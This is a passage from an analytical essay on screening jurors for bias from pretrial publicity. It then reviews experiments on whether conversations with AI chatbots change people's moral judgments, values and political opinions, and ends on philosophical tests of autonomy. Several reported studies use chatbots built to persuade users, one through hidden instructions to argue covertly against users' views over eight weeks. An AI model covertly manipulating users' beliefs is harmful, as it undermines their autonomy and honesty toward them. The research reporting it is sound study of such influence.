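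The acquittals are weaker evidence of the jury's impartiality than the majority suggested. A juror whose estimate of the odds of guilt has doubled because of the news will still acquit on a count with little evidence behind it. The mixed verdict shows that the jurors distinguished between the counts, but they could still have been too ready to convict on the other nineteen.

The screening in Skilling's case was much more thorough than in Mu'Min's. The trial judge mailed 400 people a questionnaire with 77 questions, most drafted by the defence. He exempted about 90 people for hardship, and the two sides agreed to excuse another 119 for bias, hardship or disability. The judge then asked the remaining candidates individually what they had read and which stories they remembered. After five hours, he had 38 qualified people, from whom the lawyers chose twelve jurors and four alternates.

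Even this procedure relied on what people said about themselves. One woman wrote on her questionnaire that Skilling probably knew he was breaking the law. In court, she said she had no opinion either way, did not know what she had been thinking when she wrote that, and could be fair. The judge seated her, and the Supreme Court deferred to him because he had watched her answer his questions. Her written answer may have been more candid, since she gave it without a judge in front of her.

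### Whether jurors can recognise their own bias

Lawyers sometimes call "Can you be fair and impartial?" the magic question, because a challenge for cause will probably fail once a juror has answered yes. Robertson, Yokum and Palmer explain in *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias* that jurors can correct for an influence only if they notice it, want to correct for it, know how far and in which direction it has moved them, and can adjust by that amount. To answer the question, they must predict before hearing any evidence whether they will meet these conditions, then report that prediction honestly.

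The researchers tested this question in an experiment published in full in 2019. Half of the mock jurors read an article that portrayed a defendant very negatively and would have been inadmissible at trial, while the other half read something irrelevant. All of them then answered questions, based on Supreme Court guidance, about their impartiality and watched a 32-minute video of a medical malpractice trial. They gave individual verdicts, and those who found the defendant negligent also decided how much to award for pain and suffering.

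The damaging article led to more verdicts against the defendant and higher awards. The researchers then removed everyone who had admitted bias, as a judge would, but the article still increased awards dramatically among the remaining jurors. Most jurors had said they could be impartial, and those who had read the article were no more likely to admit bias than those who had not. Jurors who admitted bias were also no more likely than the others to find against the defendant.

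This last comparison is less certain than the others because so few people admitted bias. But the small number is also a serious problem for screening, because even if every admission had been accurate, removing those few people could not have eliminated an effect spread across half the group.

The earlier experiments suggest why honest people fail this test. In the average study, hostile news raised the conviction rate by about 16 percentage points. If such news never makes anyone more likely to acquit, it changes the votes of about 16 readers in every 100. The other 84 would vote the same way regardless, so most people who promise that the news will not affect their verdict are right. But the 16 make the same promise, so it does not help the judge identify them.

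Robertson and colleagues also asked people whether other jurors who had read the same article would be biased, since people usually judge others' biases better than their own. Far more people said yes. Asking about others might help people acknowledge bias they would not admit in themselves, but it flagged so many jurors that a court might struggle to fill a jury. People who had read the irrelevant article also tended to think others would be biased, and the researchers could not confirm that the question identified biased jurors more accurately.

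They acknowledge that jurors in a real courthouse might assess themselves better, or might feel even more pressure to appear fair. Observations of real trials make the second possibility plausible. Rose and Diamond cite a 1976 study in which Balch and colleagues recorded more than 2,000 replies from prospective jurors, all but two of which were the expected answer. In 13 felony trials that Rose observed, judges removed no one for cause who claimed they could be fair. One of those people was a prospective juror in a rape trial who had been raped as a child.

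Judges also respond to how confidently prospective jurors say they can be fair. Rose and Diamond gave judges and lawyers descriptions of prospective jurors with troubling backgrounds, based on appeals and the researchers' own observations in court. Some of these jurors said "I would be fair", while others were only "pretty sure". The more confident phrase made removal less likely, although judges and lawyers rated these jurors as unlikely to be fair whichever phrase they used. When members of the public read the same descriptions, the wording made no difference to their judgements. Rose and Diamond think the judge's role explains the effect. Diamond and Hans add that judges dislike telling a citizen "I don't believe you".

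### What better questions reveal

Questioning prospective jurors privately and individually uncovers information that a show of hands does not. Gregory Mize, a trial judge in Washington, D.C., usually questioned about sixty prospective jurors as a group and then interviewed those who had answered yes to something. He later began to interview those who had stayed silent too. According to Diamond and Hans, 44 of 427 silent people in civil cases told him something legally significant. In 27 of 30 criminal trials, these interviews led him to remove between one and four people for cause, including one who said she was the defendant's fiancée.

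Some of what Mize learned was unrelated to prior influence. One person could not speak English, and another was an alcoholic who had begun to shake. Mize's experience is good evidence that group questioning misses important facts, but he did not measure whether the extra interviews changed any verdicts.

A survey before the trial of John Walker Lindh, an American captured with the Taliban in Afghanistan, shows why it also matters what potential jurors are asked. Three quarters of those surveyed said they could be fair jurors. One promised to be "more than fair", but elsewhere in the survey called Lindh a probable traitor and terrorist and said he must be "guilty of something". A judge who asked only about fairness would have had no reason to doubt this person.

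*The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* (Salerno, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) compared general and specific questions more systematically. Its three experiments, with 2,041 people recruited online, each used a different civil case: an insurance dispute, a wrongful birth claim and a missed diagnosis. Some participants answered minimal questions about their legal experience and whether they thought they were biased. Others answered detailed questions about their attitudes to lawsuits, the kinds of people and companies involved, and the relevant law. A third group answered no questions before judging the case.

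Neither the minimal questions nor demographic information predicted people's verdicts or the damages they awarded. Most of the detailed questions predicted both. Some people gave answers so extreme that a judge would probably have removed them for cause. People can therefore give useful information about their attitudes even when they cannot say how those attitudes will affect them.

A juror whose answer predicts a verdict may still be fair. Someone who thinks most lawsuits are frivolous may be prejudiced against plaintiffs, but someone who has worked in a hospital may simply understand medical evidence differently. Diamond and Hans want judges to remove unduly biased jurors and keep as wide a range of views as possible. They accept that detailed questionnaires will sometimes reduce that range.

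Who asks the questions may matter too, although the evidence is mixed. Skilling's trial judge refused to let the lawyers lead the questioning because he had found that jurors were more open with judges. Diamond and Hans cite a 1987 experiment in which lawyers got more candid answers than judges did. In Massachusetts, questioning by lawyers added less than a minute per juror. About a quarter of the challenges for cause arose while the lawyers were asking questions, and judges granted 62% of those. The judges might have identified some of these jurors without the lawyers' questions.

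### Whether rehabilitation changes jurors

Salerno and colleagues also tested rehabilitation. Half of the participants watched a short video before reading the case. In it, a judge explained that they might hold views that could bias them and asked whether they could put these views aside and apply the law. They answered yes or no. The video did not reduce the effect of their attitudes on their decisions, but it made them more likely to say afterwards that they had been unbiased.

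If real questioning has the same effect, it would make screening worse. The judge would reduce the juror's doubts about being impartial without reducing the bias, then treat the juror's new confidence as a reason to keep that person. However, a recorded message to an online participant is much weaker than a conversation with a judge in court, so rehabilitation may do more in court than it did in the study.

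Crocker and Kovera (2010) obtained more favourable results with a more realistic procedure in *The Effects of Rehabilitative Voir Dire on Juror Bias and Decision Making*. A judge asked biased and unbiased mock jurors either standard or rehabilitative questions before they watched a trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. Those asked the rehabilitative questions gave lower ratings of guilt, and their attitudes to the insanity defence and views of the defendant's mental state also changed. A second experiment found no sign that the questions led people to guess at the judge's opinion of the case.

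But the rehabilitation questions had a similar influence on unbiased jurors, who had no bias to correct. In the odds model, suppose that the evidence justifies odds of 3 to 1, an unbiased juror holds those odds, and a biased juror is at 6 to 1. If rehabilitation multiplies everyone's odds by 0.8, the biased juror falls from 86% to 83%, closer to the 75% that the evidence supports, while the unbiased juror falls from 75% to 71%, further from it. The biased juror's odds are still twice the unbiased juror's.

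Rehabilitation may make jurors pay more attention to the evidence, or it may only make them more lenient. Leniency would still help a defendant facing biased jurors, but not a prosecutor whose jurors had read news sympathetic to the defendant. A follow-up project, which the National Science Foundation (2009) funded, addressed this uncertainty by varying the strength of the evidence of insanity. If rehabilitation makes jurors pay more attention to the evidence, their verdicts should depend more on which version they see. If it only makes them lenient, they should acquit more often in both versions.

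In *Improving the Accuracy of Juror Self-Reports of Bias*, a later dissertation that Kovera supervised, Gordon found that mock jurors overwhelmingly promised to be impartial after reading news about a case, but the news still affected their verdicts. Gordon tried to reduce the pressure on them to give the expected answer, but this neither made their answers more accurate nor reduced their bias.

### When nearly everyone has an opinion

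In April 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, had to find jurors who could be fair to both Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk claimed that Altman had persuaded him to fund OpenAI with a promise to keep it a nonprofit, then broke that promise. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Case Will Test Jury Process for Rich and Famous* (2026) explained that the court could not remove everyone who had an opinion of either man. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent out questionnaires to identify the people with the strongest views. She had said that jurors might dislike both sides equally, so the two biases could partly cancel out.

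The answers in court suggested more dislike of Musk than of Altman. According to DW's *Musk vs. OpenAI trial gets underway* (2026), a city employee called Musk "a jerk" and a retiree said Musk did not care about people. Several others recognised Altman's name but had no strong opinion of him.

The judge and lawyers questioned a pool of 40 people for five hours and seated nine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026). Only one person said he could not put aside his feelings about Musk, and the judge removed him for cause. She denied the lawyers' other requests to remove people for bias, saying that the jurors respected the judicial process and seemed willing to set their opinions aside. Each side then used its five peremptory strikes, removing ten more people without giving a reason.

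The judge was applying the rule from *Irvin*, and she had questioned people closely before accepting their answers. She had forty people for nine seats, so she had some room to remove more. The one she did remove had said he doubted he could be fair, and Robertson and colleagues found such self-assessments uninformative. Someone who dislikes Musk just as much but is more confident of being fair would have stayed.

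Jury consultants often argue that such opinions matter less as a trial goes on. Ellen Leggett, a jury consultant, told Bloomberg Government that jurors focus on personalities at first, but that "the evidence in the case takes over". The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict cannot show whether she is right, because jurors who disliked him would have voted the same way as jurors who found his case weak. The verdict was also only advisory, so the judge would have made the final decision even if the jurors had been biased.

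### Moving the trial, waiting and warning jurors

A change of venue can work very well when the publicity is local. In the Sean Bell study, most of the New Yorkers already knew about the case but hardly any of the Bostonians did, so a Boston jury would have contained few people with prior knowledge to set aside. State borders and the burden on witnesses make the move difficult, but moving the trial removes the influence without anyone having to recognise it.

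A trial has to be moved far enough to escape the publicity. Irvin's lawyers got his trial moved only to the next county, where newspapers carrying the same stories reached about 95% of homes. The trial judge refused a second move because an Indiana statute allowed only one. For people as famous as Musk and Altman, there may be nowhere suitable in the country.

Postponing a trial relies on jurors forgetting what they have heard, which in the experiments worked better for factual reports than for emotional ones. Shortly before Skilling's trial, one of his co-defendants pleaded guilty, and the judge postponed the trial by two weeks. Only two of the prospective jurors he later questioned recalled the plea, and neither served on the jury. The others may never have noticed the news, so their answers are poor evidence that the delay helped.

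Judges also instruct jurors to ignore what they have heard outside court. This takes the court almost no effort, but it requires the same mental work from jurors as the magic question. According to Temple Law School's summary of the experiment by Ruva and Coy, such instructions have limited effect. An instruction might even backfire, because trying to suppress a thought can make it come to mind more easily. Researchers planned to use the follow-up project on rehabilitation to test whether this happens to jurors who are concentrating on something else.

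Education about bias has not done better. A federal court in Washington State made a video to teach jurors about implicit biases, which people do not know they have. *Trial by Tabloid* randomly assigned 330 students to read publicity or unrelated articles, and later showed some of them the video before a murder trial. It did not reduce the effect of the publicity. The video addressed implicit bias in general, so one about news coverage might work better. It did not teach students which of their impressions of the defendant came from the articles.

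### What screening needs

Screening works best when the court knows the harmful influence and can ask directly whether a person encountered it. Robertson and colleagues suggest removing anyone who has seen a prejudicial report, suffered the same kind of injury or met one of the parties, without asking whether that person can be fair. Jurors can report whether they read that the defendant confessed far more reliably than they can predict whether it will affect them.

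The table compares the two approaches in a pool of 100 people. It is based on two illustrative assumptions: 5% of people admit to bias whether or not they have read the damaging report, and 90% of those who have read it say they have when asked.

| Whom the judge removes | If 40 of the 100 have read the report | If 90 of the 100 have read it |
|---|---|---|
| People who say they cannot be fair | 95 people remain, 40% of them readers | 95 people remain, 90% of them readers |
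| People who say they have read the report | 64 people remain, 6% of them readers | 19 people remain, 47% of them readers |

Asking prospective jurors whether they can be fair doesn't change the proportion who have read the report, because readers and non-readers give the same answers. Asking whether they have read it removes most of the readers from the first pool and still leaves plenty of people for a jury. In the second pool, 19 people remain after that question, and almost half of them are readers who had forgotten the report or did not admit to reading it. If the two sides then used a total of ten peremptory strikes, only nine people would be left.

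A court can call more people, but a jury drawn only from those who missed a major story may be unusual. The justices in *Irvin* thought that nearly all of the people best qualified to serve would have some impression of an important case. Removals for cause can also make juries less representative in other ways. According to research that Diamond and Hans cite, Black people made up 33% of the jury pool in Louisiana but 59% of those whom prosecutors successfully challenged for cause.

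When there is no single report to ask prospective jurors about, judges can ask about attitudes, as Salerno and colleagues did. They then have to decide which attitudes are prejudices and which are ordinary differences of opinion, and find enough people without the disqualifying attitude. In the Musk case, removing everyone with a low opinion of him would have left only the minority who liked him or had not formed a view.

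## Experiments on whether conversations with AI change people's values

Unlike a juror who has read about a confession, a person who has talked with an AI system every day for years can't point to a single report that may have influenced them. How much this matters for a citizens' assembly depends on whether such conversations change people's values and how long the changes last. Researchers have begun to test both with randomised experiments. Some found shifts that were still large two weeks later, while another found a shift that had disappeared by the participants' next task.

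### Attitudes, moral judgments and value priorities

An attitude on an issue is a view of a particular proposal, such as whether the government should pay everyone a basic income. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after talking with a chatbot. The researchers compared people whose chatbot had argued for a statement with people who had no persuasive conversation.

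A moral judgment is a verdict on an act. Researchers may ask how immoral it is for a manager to promote a relative who performs badly, or whether a harmful act is acceptable if it saves several lives. A person's answers to many such questions can reveal a moral inclination, a tendency to judge acts by rules or by their outcomes.

Value priorities are more general. A value here is a goal, such as achievement, security or caring for others, that someone applies in many situations, and its priority is its importance relative to the person's other goals. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, which contains 57 short descriptions of people. Participants rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 to 6. Researchers then subtract each participant's average rating from their scores, because someone who answers 5 throughout has the same priorities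 as someone who answers 3 throughout.

A chatbot can use people's values to influence a decision without changing those values. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss the defence budget with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but two framed them to appeal to people's values, one in favour of lower spending and the other in favour of higher spending. On average, participants' spending preferences moved in the direction of the framing, although a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. The chatbots may only have connected the budget choice to values participants already held.

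### Chatbots that reason from a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One reasoned from moral rules, such as not harming an innocent person, while the other favoured whatever produced the greatest overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

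The researchers scored the answers with a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall result, so the two moral theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm achieves too little to justify it, so both theories reject the act. The method compares how often a person rejects the act in each set:

*Outcome score = share rejected where the theories agree − share rejected where they conflict*

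*Rule score = share rejected where they conflict ÷ (1 − outcome score)*

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both theories condemn, and four of the ten on which they conflict, has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a rule score of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The two scores can therefore change separately. The rule score can't be calculated for anyone who always follows outcomes, because that would mean dividing by zero, so the researchers had to exclude one such person.

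The two groups had nearly identical scores at the start. The table shows the gaps between them afterwards as standardised differences (*d*), meaning the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Inclination | Straight after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| To judge by rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| To judge by outcomes | 0.98 | 0.73 |

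A difference of 0.90 means that the average person who had talked with the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rules than about 82% of the other group. For a difference of 0.53, the figure is about 70%. These effects are large for an average of about 49 exchanges with a chatbot, or two to three per dilemma.

As in the Boston half of the Sean Bell study, the gaps are between groups that researchers had pushed in opposite directions. Everyone talked with a chatbot, so we can't tell from the experiment how either group would have compared with people who had not used AI. Over the two weeks, average scores fell by 0.23 in the rule-based group and 0.16 in the outcome-based group. The difference between those declines is too small to support Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the rule-based influence partly faded while the outcome-based influence remained stable.

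A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with them, people who had used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules, and people who had used the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.67 higher on outcomes. The researchers did not follow up with these participants, so this comparison covers only the immediate effect.

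Participants in the second experiment also gave their views on eleven proposed policies that neither chatbot had discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. A statistical analysis linked the stronger inclination towards rules to a lower intention to vote for each of them, while the stronger inclination towards outcomes had no clear effect on any. The researchers had described every policy as new, so people who had become more wary of taking part in harm may have preferred to leave things as they were. However, the researchers controlled only which chatbot each participant talked to, so something else about the conversations could have changed both the moral scores and the policy views.

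The repeated dilemmas make the two-week result harder to interpret. Participants could remember the chatbot's argument about a dilemma, or their own verdict on it, without being more inclined to judge a new case the same way. Lyu and colleagues considered two weeks long enough to limit such memories, but participants had discussed each dilemma and committed to an answer. New dilemmas in the final session would have tested whether the change extended to other cases. This would matter less for an assembly considering a question its members had already discussed with AI, because a remembered argument could influence their votes directly.

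### Five-minute chats about right and wrong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter conversations with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot discussed four of the acts and tried to change the participant's rating, while for the other four it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

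The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating of an act was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. The average rating of acts that participants had first judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chat, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. Only 26 of the 47 people who returned had also judged some of the discussed acts mildly. Their ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7.

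Ratings vary from day to day, so an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by one closer to the person's average, even without persuasion. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, regression to the mean could be mistaken for a lasting effect of the chatbot.

Teng and colleagues checked for it by looking separately at the acts that participants first rated above 5 but did not discuss. Those ratings stayed about the same straight after the neutral chat, while ratings of the discussed acts fell, so the immediate effect appears to be real. But over the next two weeks, ratings of the undiscussed acts fell significantly, while ratings of the discussed acts held steady. The researchers treat this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means the gap between the two narrowed. Their check does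 not test whether a gap remained between the first rating and the last, so the two-week effect is much less certain than the immediate one.

The researchers also describe the effect as growing stronger over time, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the chat. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the persuasion went unnoticed. This is only indirect evidence, since someone can like a chatbot and still notice the persuasion.

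### A chatbot that does not take sides

People also ask AI to help them think through a decision, without wanting a moral argument. Rahman, Sadek and Desai studied this use in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), with 200 American adults. Each participant considered three real dilemmas posted online, all of which set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, the writer had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked living where they were. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person and completed a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire, so they never rated the same description twice.

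Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed these systems to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

The main score measured how much more importance people gave to personal goals than to social ones. The personal goals were openness to change (including independence and new experiences) and self-enhancement (including success and power). The social goals were conservation (including security and tradition) and self-transcendence (including concern for others).

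People who talked with an AI system moved towards personal goals compared with those who read the fixed text. The shifts were 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (standardised differences of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Most of the change came from self-enhancement, and people did not report much less concern for others. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

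When the gap disappeared, about a third of the narrowing came from the readers moving towards personal goals. Their scores rose by 0.11 points from the second dilemma to the third, while the scores of people who had talked with AI fell by 0.20 to 0.27. Because the readers had also seen AI-written text, the experiment cannot show what would have happened to people without any AI. Each comparison had a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so a small shift could have lasted undetected.

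Even a brief shift matters if someone makes a decision during it. A person who accepts the job and moves to another city has to live with the result after their priorities return to normal. But isolation should work well against a shift that fades this quickly. If an assembly's organisers collected phones on Friday evening, the shift would be gone before members began deliberating on Saturday.

### Why the results differ

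These experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Chatbot's role | What participants answered | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Reasoned from one moral theory | The same 20 dilemmas each time | After two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Tried to change a rating | Questions about the same eight acts each time | After about two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Helped people think without taking a side | Different parts of a values questionnaire | After the next task |

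The chatbot's aim may be the most important difference. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment without AI, by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Value priorities can therefore change for weeks when someone sets out to change them.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also suggests that the aim matters. Intellectual humility is a readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. Reflective conversations with AI raised participants' humility scores by a standardised difference of 0.41, and the effect was practically the same 14 days later, though with 400 participants the margin of error would allow for a loss of nearly half the effect. Because intellectual humility is a general trait, lasting effects of AI may not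 be limited to verdicts on cases people have already discussed.

The kind of question could also explain some of the difference. People can answer a familiar dilemma by recalling an argument, but that helps less when a questionnaire asks how much they resemble a stranger. Results can depend heavily on what researchers measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the effects of AI conversations on opinions were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their opinions, but the least effective way to get them to act.

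The amount of conversation also differed, as Lyu's participants discussed 20 dilemmas while Rahman's had one conversation. None of these experiments gave the same people both a set of dilemmas and a values questionnaire, so they cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's aim from those of the questions and the conversations' length.

### How long persuasion by AI lasts

Researchers have followed political attitudes for longer than moral judgments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Both argued for positions on British policy in typed conversations, which typically lasted about 14 minutes in the first experiment. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade gave their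 opinions again.

Among these people, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error for AI runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so about 3% to 26% of the original effect may have remained. In a separate experiment, conversations with AI persuaded people to give more to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later the conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

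In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

| What the conversation changed | Time until the later measurement | Share of the first effect remaining |
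|---|---|---|
| Value priorities, after a neutral chat | One task | Almost none |
| Inclination to judge by rules | Two weeks | 59% |
| Inclination to judge by outcomes | Two weeks | 74% |
| Intellectual humility | Two weeks | Practically all |
| Opinion of social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Opinions on British policies | Five to ten months | About 14% |

These figures suggest that a conversation can have effects for weeks, but that most of its effect on political opinions disappears within a year. They come from different people, subjects and kinds of conversation, so they do not track the decline of a single influence. One persuasive chat in winter would probably have little effect on how an assembly member votes the following autumn. But people who use AI every day may meet the same influence again before its earlier effect has faded.

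### Weeks of repeated use

Velez and colleagues' main experiment tested repeated exposure. They built an AI assistant for 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it. For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the assistant without these instructions, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

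Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The main difficulty was finding an opportunity to persuade. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it come up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. The influence also did not clearly build up. Weekly surveys found no detectable effect during the eight weeks, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages but did not change their opinions more.

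This is strong evidence that hidden arguments about one policy have little effect in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about the effect of an assistant's values, which could shape its advice on many subjects. An assistant that usually gave more attention to personal success than to family obligations could do so when discussing jobs, money and relationships, even if users never asked about politics. Everyone in the experiment also used an AI assistant, so comparing the groups would not reveal any influence common to all such assistants.

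*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of repeated conversations between people and AI. Over four weeks in spring 2025, 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week with the same AI system about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

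The data could show whether people report more or less change as the weeks pass, but Carrillo and colleagues describe the collection and do not report such a trend. There was no group without AI, and only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered met the requirements for completion and data quality. The question about opinion change also does not measure the direction of the change or any influence that people failed to notice. The mock jurors in the earlier experiments could not reliably identify bias in themselves, so users of AI may not be able to either.

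*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) analysed what people wrote in conversations with AI over a month. Measured agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while measured independent thinking stayed at around 7%. People may have become more willing to defer, but they may also have agreed more often because the AI's arguments were good or because they were tired of arguing.

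A four-week randomised trial of chatbot use, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, measured wellbeing rather than values. The researchers varied whether people used text or voice and what kinds of conversation they had. These differences had no detectable effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely.

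### Why years of use are hard to study

No study described here measures how years of AI use affect people's values. The longest experiment gave people persuasive messages for eight weeks, and the longest follow-up measured the remaining effects of earlier conversations after ten months. Someone who began using ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022 has now had four years of conversations. Rahman and colleagues note that people's general value priorities usually change over years, so experiments lasting a few weeks could miss a gradual effect. Such short experiments could also exaggerate the long-term effect if people learn to discount an assistant's advice.

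Many participants were experienced users of generative AI when the experiments began. Those in Hong Kong had used it for an average of about 26 months. An experiment with such people measures the effect of one more conversation, because any effect of their earlier use on their values is already included in the baseline.

Comparing the values of people who use AI with those of people who do not could mislead researchers, because people choose whether to use it. Suppose half of 1,000 people put their careers first, and 80% of that half use AI, compared with 40% of the other half. Among the 600 users, 67% would put their careers first, compared with 25% of the 400 non-users. This difference would exist even if AI had never changed anyone's values. Following the same people over time would help, but someone who starts using AI heavily after getting a demanding job may change priorities because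 of the job.

Finding a suitable comparison group is also becoming harder. Teng and colleagues cite estimates of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 150 million for Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. If few people use both, the two services together have about a billion users. In the Italian study, 91% of participants had heard of systems such as ChatGPT by spring 2025. People who still avoid AI may differ from users in age, work, income or distrust of technology, all of which may be related to their values. They also read text that others wrote with AI and talk with people who use it, so they are not free of its influence.

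How often people use AI is a poor measure of how much moral or political influence they receive from it. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its AI model, Claude, in the last week of September 2026, which found that about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Two people who use AI every day could therefore have very different exposure to such influence if one asks for computer code and the other asks for advice about family disputes.

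The systems change too. Lyu's chatbots and some of those in the Italian study used GPT-4o, while Rahman's participants used GPT-5.4 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini. Anyone who has used AI for several years has talked with several systems, which may have given different advice. By the time researchers had measured the effects of using one system for several years, most people would probably be using another.

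A randomised trial could solve the problem of people choosing their own exposure, but it would be difficult to run for long. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 adults, comparing people given free access to an AI system with people who are not. According to the proposal, people in the comparison group might use other AI tools, those given access might not use it consistently, and six months might be too short to detect lasting changes in political attitudes.

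## When earlier influence makes a judgment unfair

Judges screen jurors so that the verdict will rest on the evidence admitted in court, and a newspaper report of an inadmissible confession is plainly an influence to keep out. Citizens who decide a public question have no list of permitted influences. They are supposed to bring their values with them, and earlier influences shaped those values too, since "no person is self-made", as Christman (1991) wrote in *Autonomy and Personal History*.

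Ruth, an invented example, is a member of a citizens' assembly on the care of old people. Four years ago she thought that adult children should look after their parents, even if that meant giving up their careers. Since then she has asked a chatbot hundreds of questions about jobs, money and quarrels with her brother. It usually asked what she wanted for herself and suggested ways to protect her time. She now thinks that children owe their parents affection and visits, but that the state should provide the care. The assembly will vote on whether to spend public money on care homes or on payments to relatives who give up work.

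Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a value is a person's own. If Ruth's view fails such a test, her vote partly belongs to whoever shaped that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, there is wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction undermine autonomy, or self-government, but the line between influences that undermine it and those that merely play a part in it is "extremely elusive".

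### Present endorsement

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 test for free will depends only on a person's present state of mind. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, while a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Suppose Ruth wants to take a job in another city and also wants to stay near her mother. If she wants her desire for the job to be the one that moves her, and it does, she acts with free will. In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) calls this account structuralist because it depends on how a person's desires fit together, not on where they came from.

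Frankfurt later put this more bluntly in a passage that Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*. He wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and the desire is reasonably well integrated with the rest of the person's outlook, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Ruth's view of family duty would therefore be her own as long as she holds it without reservation, and nobody would need to read her conversations to establish that.

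The main objection is that an influence can produce the endorsement as well as the desire. In a story that Cyr adapts from Mele, psychologists replace the values of a kind woman named Beth with those of a cruel man while she sleeps. She wakes wanting to kill a neighbour, reflects on the desire, finds it fits her new values and kills him. Beth meets Frankfurt's conditions, but many people think she did not act freely. Ruth's case is much milder but has the same difficulty. If years of advice taught her to ask first whether a plan meets her own needs, she will use that standard to judge the view the advice gave her.

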